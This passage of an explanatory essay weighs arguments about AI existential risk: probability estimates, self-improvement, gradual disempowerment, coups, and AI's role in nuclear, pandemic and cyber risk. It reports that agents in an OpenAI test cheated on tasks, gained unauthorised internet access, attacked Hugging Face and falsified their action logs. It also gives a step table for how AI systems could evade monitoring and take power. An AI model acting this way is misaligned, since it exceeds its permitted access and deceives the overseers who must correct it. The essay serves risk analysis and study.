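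The 65% forecast for technological feasibility now looks much too low. If we raise it to 100% and keep the other estimates the same, the result rises to about 8%, or about 10% if we also treat the incentives as certain. This update is rough, because evidence that such systems are feasible may also change someone's view of how hard they are to control.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can understate the risk, because the product covers only one route to catastrophe and there may be others. If one route has a 5% chance of occurring and an independent route has a 3% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or about 8%. For this reason, Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and says he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises. He does not count cases in which AI gives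 too much power to the wrong people.

The number of steps also affects the result. Many people are reluctant to give any claim about the future more than 90%. Ten claims at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty multiply to 12%, so an argument can look weak just because someone has split it into many steps. People may also forget that each probability has to assume that the earlier claims are true. If two claims are each 50% likely but always true or false together, the chance that both are true is 50%. Treating them as independent gives 25%.

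A badly chosen premise can push the answer too high. Carlsmith's appendix has a version of the argument with only three claims, which he rates at 65%, 35% and 20%, again giving about 5%. The third claim combines several conditions, including unintended power-seeking, its growth to a global scale and the failure of every attempt to stop it. A reader who saw only that claim might easily give it 50%, which would raise the total to 11%. A vague premise can also push the answer too high. If "seeks power" means taking one unauthorised action in the early steps and fighting humanity for control in the later ones, multiplying the steps no longer gives the probability of a single chain of events.

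Carlsmith has two more general worries. His story is very specific, and specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Carlsmith was writing before chatbots were in wide use. The clearest change since then is in the length of task that AI can complete by itself. *When AI builds itself*, published by the developer Anthropic in June 2026, reports that in March 2024 the company's best Claude model could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was about an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours, which was close to the limit of what its tests could measure.

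In some situations, AI is also better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They also describe an early proof of concept in which an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a project called Glasswing.

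AI companies also use AI to build AI. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In one of its regular tests, Anthropic asks a model to speed up the code for training a small AI system. Claude's average speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a separate project, AI agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, although their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring.

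A more direct measure is the share of the research that AI does with only high-level supervision. At Anthropic, that share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. But they also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

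These results leave little doubt that machines can exceed people at some kinds of work that bring power, even if not yet at all of them. Companies also have clear incentives to build such machines. Chan and colleagues note that investment by AI companies is now a larger share of the US economy than spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

There is less evidence on goals and control, but it is no longer purely theoretical. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test instead communicated over a makeshift message board. They gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is a small example of AI systems exceeding their permitted access and interfering with oversight. But the damage was far below a trillion dollars,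 and we can infer little from the incident about whether people could contain a much more capable system.

### Is AI a normal technology?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still reject the conclusion, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in their influential essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they do not mean that AI is unimportant. They think utopians and doomsayers both picture AI as something like a separate species, and they reject that picture.

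Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating three stages, which Narayanan's slides call invention, innovation and diffusion. For language models, invention produces the model, innovation turns it into products such as a code editor, and diffusion happens as people and organisations adopt those products and adapt to them. Each stage has its own pace. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind capability because institutions and regulators slow it down. They also think benchmark scores are poor evidence of economic impact, because most professional work is nothing like the professional exams that models can pass.

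The same reasoning casts doubt on the step from intelligence to power. A system can be very capable without having much power to change the world, because that power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. On this view, society can let AI systems become more capable while limiting their power. Carlsmith partly agrees, warning that it is a big step from seeking power to getting it, since a system might need money, laboratories, factories or human helpers, and people might notice.

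Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making societies better at absorbing many kinds of shocks. They warn that drastic measures to control a superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

One reply, oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. She concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but thinks that is the wrong question, because a technology can spread slowly and still change human life more than any before it.

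I think a stronger reply would start with AI companies, where adoption has been fast. Hospitals may take decades to trust a new system, but AI companies can use a new model in their own research almost as soon as they have trained it. Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to over 80% in less than a year and a half. AI is unusually easy to adopt in software, since programmers can test code quickly and the companies understand their own work. But a system might be dangerous even before the rest of the economy adopts it.

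### The dispute over self-improvement

Fast adoption inside AI companies matters most if the resulting progress in AI speeds up further progress. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this would continue for long. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improvement will make the general intelligence of artificial agents grow faster and faster, and that this growth will cause a break in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the hypothesis's defenders have not given enough support for the growth they assume.

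Bostrom's version shows what is in dispute. In *Superintelligence*, he treats the rate of improvement as a ratio:

Rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how strongly a system resists further improvement. If intelligence doubles every 18 months while human effort stays constant, recalcitrance must be falling as systems become more capable. If the system also starts to supply the effort, its rate of improvement grows with the square of its intelligence, which in this model becomes infinite in a finite time.

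Thorstad rejects the 18-month figure. Computer hardware has improved exponentially for fifty years, but according to a summary of his paper, he sees diminishing gains in intelligence from that improvement. That would mean recalcitrance has been rising. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further step takes more work.

AI progress could still speed up despite diminishing returns, because the number of AI researchers could grow faster than the difficulty of the research. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had already proposed asking what return an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. Chan and colleagues measure this return with r, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI does all the research, a doubling in efficiency also doubles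 the effective workforce.

If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes the workforce only about 1.4 times larger, and progress slows down. If r is 1.5, it makes the workforce about 2.8 times larger, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is 1, much as it was for Fermi's reactor. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

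Those conditions are far from certain, and the estimates of r come from limited data. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Training time could also slow progress, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Some research tasks may resist automation, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that these would eventually hold back overall progress if AI became more efficient without learning to do them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that improvement over a few generations of AI does not show that the acceleration will last.

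Measurements of the current speed-up are poor as well. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It is also unclear how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that working five times faster would be enough, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that doubling the pace would take productivity gains about ten times those the company observes.

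Some outside researchers are unimpressed. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The companies have a commercial interest in seeming close to a breakthrough, but we can't tell from that whether their figures are wrong.

The philosophical paper *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between the two camps. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI abilities in ways that matter for safety. Chan and colleagues think the speed-up is not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

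The wider argument for AI risk can hold even if Thorstad is right. None of Carlsmith's six claims requires an intelligence explosion, and he says he gives rapid self-improvement less weight than some earlier writers did. Systems that improved steadily over decades could still gain more power than people could take back. An intelligence explosion would mainly make that outcome more likely, since people would have less time to notice and correct failures.

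## How could AI itself cause harm on that scale?

Carlsmith's six claims don't specify how AI systems would take power from people. Researchers describe three main ways people could lose power. AI systems could escape human control fairly suddenly, but only if they are misaligned. Even without misalignment, people could lose influence slowly as AI takes over the work of running society, or a small group could use AI to seize power and keep it.

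These routes need not end in extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but never regain real influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause one of these outcomes isn't evidence that it could cause the others. Extinction needs a separate argument because people live in so many places and circumstances that even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors.

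### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. Most writing on the subject assumes a decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The trigger could be modest enough that a healthier society would have absorbed it.

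Kasirzadeh's main example is a "perfect storm" of manipulation by AI assistants, cyber attacks, mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights. Researchers usually treat such harms as a matter of AI ethics, separate from existential risk. In 2023, for instance, Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation overlooks how the harms could add up.

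In an accumulative catastrophe, AI is mostly a risk factor, and the hazard that triggers the final collapse could be a war or a financial crash. This makes the process easier to interrupt, because reducing any of the harms should help. The hardest claim to defend is that the collapse would be existential. Weakened societies do break down, but a collapse is existential only if nobody ever rebuilds, and lost trust or privacy doesn't explain why nobody could.

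### Sudden loss of control

Older accounts of a decisive catastrophe usually feature a single superintelligent machine that outwits everyone. A more recent version begins inside an AI company, with many copies of systems that may be only somewhat more capable than today's. Ajeya Cotra of METR outlines this version in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). The table breaks her account into steps and adds where each could fail.

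| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| A developer trains capable systems that pursue unintended goals | Better training, or tests that reveal the problem |
| Copies get around their restrictions and keep running unnoticed inside the company | Strict isolation, and staff who check what the systems are doing |
| They weaken the monitoring that should catch them | Monitoring that the systems cannot reach |
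| The company gives them more computing power and lets them work on newer models | A pause, or newer models that do not cooperate with the old ones |
| Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems | Several suppliers, and people who can still do the work |
| The systems use that dependence to take power | Enough weapons, infrastructure and organised people outside their control |

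A failure at any step would end this particular attempt. The fourth step looks especially difficult for the AI systems. They would need newer, more capable models to share their goals, so they would face much the same alignment problem that human developers have not solved. But models that a company trains in similar ways might cooperate without anyone arranging it.

The last steps leave people little time to improvise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. Their priorities included tougher critical infrastructure, a way to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

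### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on the early steps is the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two METR staff members, including Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 logs of their actions and written reasoning.

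OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. A fault in the test made some of the tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and one of them set up a message board on infrastructure that the agents shared. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

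Within four hours, the agents had a general method of producing the hidden data without doing the task (Greenblatt, 2026). They could have submitted that data and passed. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fool a check that OpenAI was not running. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, which was mainly meant to find out how the scorer operated.

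About 700 agents joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined, even though agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They also cooperated in ways that did not improve their own scores. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others accepted experiments that would probably make them fail so that the rest could learn from the result.

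Some AI agents tampered with the records of what they had done. METR found at least 96 logs, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. According to Greenblatt, the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But the same techniques could mislead a person who read the logs.

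Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that for several days, nobody at OpenAI knew its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not explain, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. People could still stop the agents, so this was not a full loss of control, but OpenAI could not act to stop an attack it didn't know about.

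Cotra wrote that, starting from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, this incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In a typical case of that earlier cheating, a single agent edited a test so that it would pass. She also expected that by about February 2027 agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

The 50% figure is an impression with no agreed scale behind it. It mainly reflects how far the agents' behaviour had moved towards large-scale cooperation, ambition and deception. The incident looks much further from a takeover when measured against the steps in the table. The agents got around their restrictions and began corrupting the records, but they were pursuing a passing score, which gave them little reason to stay hidden for years or seek wider power. Cotra herself notes that they weren't trying very hard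 to be sneaky. It is still worrying that they showed several of the necessary abilities in pursuit of such a trivial goal.

The investigation leaves large gaps. It covered only 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards from May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs, and that model had produced roughly 5% of the activity.

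OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that no undisclosed removal was important to its conclusions. Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued that an investigation on these terms was too narrow, and one denied that it was independent. These are fair complaints about what remains unknown, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but they give little reason to doubt that the attack happened roughly as described. The attack was also not a complete anomaly, since METR had already documented dozens of incidents of AI misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

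### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of the future even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. People influence these systems visibly through voting and consumer choice. They also have influence because the systems can't function without their work, which is easy to overlook since every society has depended on it.

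In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas have an incentive to supply it, and because the buyers earn money from their own work. If AI did most of that work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human staff would lose business to competitors that used AI. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and what ordinary people want to buy would have less influence on it.

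Governments would also depend less on their citizens. They now need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even autocrats some reason to educate people and keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lived off AI profits to today's oil states, which tend to be less responsive to citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. An automated police force would not refuse orders, and it might be able to predict and suppress protests before they grew.

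Something similar could happen in culture. A murderous ideology has always needed enough living followers to sustain it. If AI systems could spread and maintain an ideology by themselves, it could survive even if all its human followers died.

A healthy part of society might be able to correct the others. For example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

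Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than today but hold a shrinking share of economic power, and most economic activity would serve purposes unrelated to them. In the absolute case, they could no longer afford necessities because AI systems had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could lead to extinction without anyone planning it.

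This process could stop at several points:

- **AI might not replace most human work.** Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may compete in nearly all intellectual work, including whatever new jobs appear.
- **People might keep ownership.** They could live on shares in AI companies even without wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocracy did not starve, however, so the example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute.
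- **Democracy might survive.** Pensioners vote whether or not they pay much tax, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. It was already a democracy before it found oil, though, and it still depends on its citizens for most other things.
- **People might resist.** They could strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Kasirzadeh, for describing feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so that in their accounts society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can ruin a sound bank, and the expectation of mass unemployment could cause a political upheaval long before AI caused the unemployment. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

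His criticism is strongest for the early stages, when people have leverage to resist because employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect it to fail mainly because people will have lost this leverage, so the outcome depends heavily on whether people act before then. Even if Jedlička is right, an upheaval could itself do serious damage.

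Possible remedies include taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of important decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure the problem, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They regard restrictions on AI as stopgaps, since each one sacrifices some benefit and gives companies a reason to evade it. If only one country restricted AI, it could fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

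Better control of individual AI models would not solve this problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the route as a flowchart and reaches the same view. It concludes that much of the work would have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

### Seizure of power by a small group

A few people could also take power quickly if rulers no longer needed soldiers and officials. Even dictators now depend on others to fight for them and run the government, and those people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies, and that the most likely culprits are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

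A small group could use AI to take over a government and hold on to it. The group would need control of AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It could gain that control in three ways. An institution's leaders might openly deploy a workforce of AI systems that obey only them. Someone might secretly train a system to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a few officials might have access to AI abilities that nobody else had. The group would then use the systems in place of people who might have refused to help.

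People could intervene at each of these steps. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their most capable systems with several parties. Governments could buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier. A group without a large lead over its rivals would also face opponents with similar systems.

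A scenario in which people use AI to stage a coup requires less speculation about AI goals than sudden loss of control does, because the systems might do exactly what they were told. But they would have to be very capable, and there would have to be some way of replacing soldiers and police in the physical world. A coup in one country would be an existential catastrophe only if the new regime came to dominate the whole world, directly or through its allies, and never fell. AI makes such permanence easier to imagine, because regimes often fall when their own forces desert them or when crowds fill the streets, and automated forces could prevent both.

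People who use AI to seize power might not stay in charge. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, they have to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. A coup by humans could therefore make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves.

### Could AI kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines the narrower question of whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single good counterexample would disprove this, so they looked for one in three areas, counting an attempt as successful only if every human being died. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill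 Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions.

| Scenario | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction is possible, and the team could not say how likely | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI took further action |
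| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear what AI would add | Making enough of certain industrial gases, and hiding it |

The nuclear result rests on physical limits. Even if an AI used all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to make all the world's farmland radioactive. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, but much stronger greenhouse gases exist.

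The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help or to deceive them, and a way to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer writes that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" to carry out and that none could happen by accident. He also considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

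The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these risks, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its simplest objection is that a superintelligent machine would not have to choose from RAND's three methods. This is logically correct, because ruling out three methods would not rule out every other, and RAND could not rule out all three anyway. But as one reader complained, the Observatory doesn't offer a fourth, so its reply does little to challenge RAND's estimates of the obstacles. The Observatory is also less persuasive when it mocks the team for trying to predict a superintelligence's thoughts, because RAND was mostly calculating what weapons and gases could do, and those limits apply however intelligent the user is.

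The Observatory's main argument is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. Once an AI had taken control, it could take its time causing human extinction and use any method it chose.

The percentage is misleading because it leaves out the German army already in the country, and an AI would need some equivalent. Still, taking control requires far less killing than extinction does, and a system in control would no longer have to hide from the authorities. It would still need a reason to kill everyone, and it would first have to be able to manage without human workers. So the reply shows that the obstacles RAND identified would be weaker after a loss of control, but the loss of control needs a separate argument.

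In the passages that The Sociable quotes, RAND allows for an AI using either robots or human help to spread a pathogen, and the ability to persuade people is one of the four capabilities on RAND's list. The Observatory's objection that RAND assumes an AI would need capable robots, when it could hire or persuade people instead, therefore also fails.

RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be intentional applies only to nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating, all of which involve someone or something trying to kill people. In the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nothing would be trying to kill them. People would die out because an economy that no longer depended on them had taken the land and energy they needed to live, much as human farms and cities have destroyed the habitats of other species. RAND did not examine that case, and Kulveit and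 colleagues have not shown that it would kill everyone.

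## Does AI make the other risks larger or smaller?

AI can change the odds of a catastrophe even when every system does what its users want. A false alarm from an AI system could start a nuclear war, and a vaccine that AI helped to design could cut a pandemic short. AI probably lowers the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, since it doesn't make them more frequent and may help people see them coming. It can raise or lower the human-made risks.

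### Nuclear war

Militaries already use AI in parts of their nuclear command systems, mainly for early warning and signals processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2025), a think tank that builders of the first atomic bombs founded in 1945. How much this matters depends on the job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes an essay by Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, who places the possible uses on a scale of risk:

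| Job | What AI could do | Long's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Predict which parts will fail | Modest or negligible risk |
| Planning | Sort satellite images, plan bomber routes | On the less risky side |
| Early warning | Combine radar, infrared and intelligence data | Some risk of false alarms, probably little more than now |
| Advising a leader | Recommend responses, with pros and cons | Riskier with each step from reference book to adviser |
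| Redirecting weapons during a war | Reassign targets when a missile fails | High risk |
| Deciding to launch | Act in place of dead leaders | Extreme risk |

Early warning is the most disputed row. In 1983 a Soviet system called Oko reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Long thinks AI would add little to this danger because warning systems are already highly automated, and AI could compare new signals with records of past launches. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that no large dataset of nuclear attacks exists, so developers would have to train such a system on simulations. Both points can be true, because a system might recognise a single test launch reliably and still misread the rare signals that look like a mass attack, which are the ones that could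 start a war.

The next officer in Petrov's position might also be less sceptical. People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Horowitz expects this to be worst when a technology is new and people think it works better than it does. Later, people may instead distrust a system that has become reliable. So this kind of warning system could make war more likely in its early years and less likely afterwards.

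AI's effect on decision time is just as uncertain. A system that recognised an attack two minutes sooner would give leaders two more minutes to check the warning. But a military could use those minutes to launch sooner, and its rivals would plan for that. One speaker at the Federation's roundtable argued that delay is useful because slow diplomacy between people gives both sides a chance to back down. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants governments to use AI to create more time for decisions.

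The other main worry is that AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after a first attack, which is why several countries hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could make the submarines and launchers easier to find by combining data from many sensors. Horowitz's examples are drones that follow launchers on land and sensors in narrow sea passages, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A government that expected to lose its missiles might fire them first.

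In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two guests doubt that AI will enable an attacker to find all of a country's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers. The ocean is vast and noisy, and launchers can hide using decoys, tunnels and darkness. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time. If it had an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would find all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

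The chances of finding each submarine might not be independent, since a breakthrough that exposed one could expose the others. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, by contrast, warns that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike more feasible. It accepts that such a strike is nearly impossible today, because attackers don't know where all the launchers and submarines are and can't destroy missile silos quickly enough.

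However, a government can become dangerous merely because it fears losing its submarines. Horowitz concludes that countries with more confidence in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in risky ways. One precedent is Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system that could enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Long explains that Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and didn't trust their officers enough to delegate the launch decision to them in advance. A government with the same problems today might find an AI version of Perimetr attractive.

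Some writers think these fears are overdone. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries buy AI to save money, time or staff, and that they feel no such pressure in nuclear decisions. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) instead sees the American, Chinese and Russian militaries racing to add AI to nuclear command. The two disagree less than they seem to, because the first is about who makes the decision, while much of Kimball's concern is about the information and options that person receives.

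The same distinction limits what recent agreements can do. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Two years later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Such a promise rules out the last row of the table but does little about the rows above it.

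AI might still help reduce nuclear risk by giving governments something to agree on. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that shared concern about AI may now offer a better opening for cooperation than traditional arms control. AI could also help inspectors check that countries are keeping their promises. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable did not agree on whether AI will make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall, and there is too little evidence yet to settle the question.

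### Pandemics

AI could make an engineered pandemic more likely by reducing the expertise needed to cause one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that AI can already remove some barriers to information, but that the practical barriers are still significant, including access to materials and the laboratory skills that people learn only by doing.

Researchers have tested knowledge and practical skill separately. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues wrote difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities. The best AI model got about 44%.

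In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, with half in each group. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group finished the full set of core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether AI had helped.

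So in mid-2025, AI models could supply a great deal of knowledge that novices couldn't yet put into practice. That is reassuring about the novices and models in the trial, but it is weaker evidence about people with some scientific training, who may be held back mainly by gaps in their knowledge, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

But AI can also help scientists design vaccines, doctors diagnose infections and health agencies notice unusual outbreaks. Faster vaccine design may save less time than it seems to. Moderna designed its covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after large trials. AI would have to speed up testing and manufacturing as well to make a big difference.

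AI could also help before an outbreak starts, for example by spotting dangerous requests to companies that make DNA to order. It is almost entirely a benefit against natural pandemics, because there is no attacker for it to help. The balance is less favourable for engineered pandemics, since defenders have to protect whole populations and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

### Attacks on infrastructure

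*Converging Risks* describes cyber attacks as perhaps the most immediate way AI could contribute to a disaster. AI can find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them and change tactics as defenders respond. An attack on a power grid could also cut off communications and disrupt hospitals and banks.

AI has become very good at the first of these steps. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. By June the company was reporting more than 10,000 from the first weeks of Glasswing. The totals aren't strictly comparable, but they show that discovery has sped up quickly.

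Attackers can potentially use each flaw until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. Defenders can search their code before releasing it, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. But people still have to check reported flaws, and a hospital or power station can't always stop its equipment for an update. A surge in discoveries may therefore favour attackers at first, especially if they have similar tools, and defenders later. The length of the dangerous period depends mostly on the speed of repair, which AI can also increase.

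Even a very damaging attack could fall well short of a global catastrophe. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread by itself between computers and did more than $10 billion of damage, according to an estimate that *Converging Risks* cites. That is close to the figure Bostrom and Cirkovic considered too small. An attack would have to be about a thousand times worse to reach their upper marker of $10 trillion, which covid-19 reached. Infrastructure attacks may matter more as a risk factor. If a country's power failed during a military crisis and its leaders didn't know why, they might blame the wrong enemy.

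### Does delay make us safer?

In the title of his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky called AI a "positive and negative factor in global risk." AI may be a positive factor because a safe and very capable system could reduce every other risk on the list, for example by designing better vaccines or helping rivals verify a peace agreement. If so, each year without such a system prolongs exposure to those risks, which is a reason against delay even for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes.

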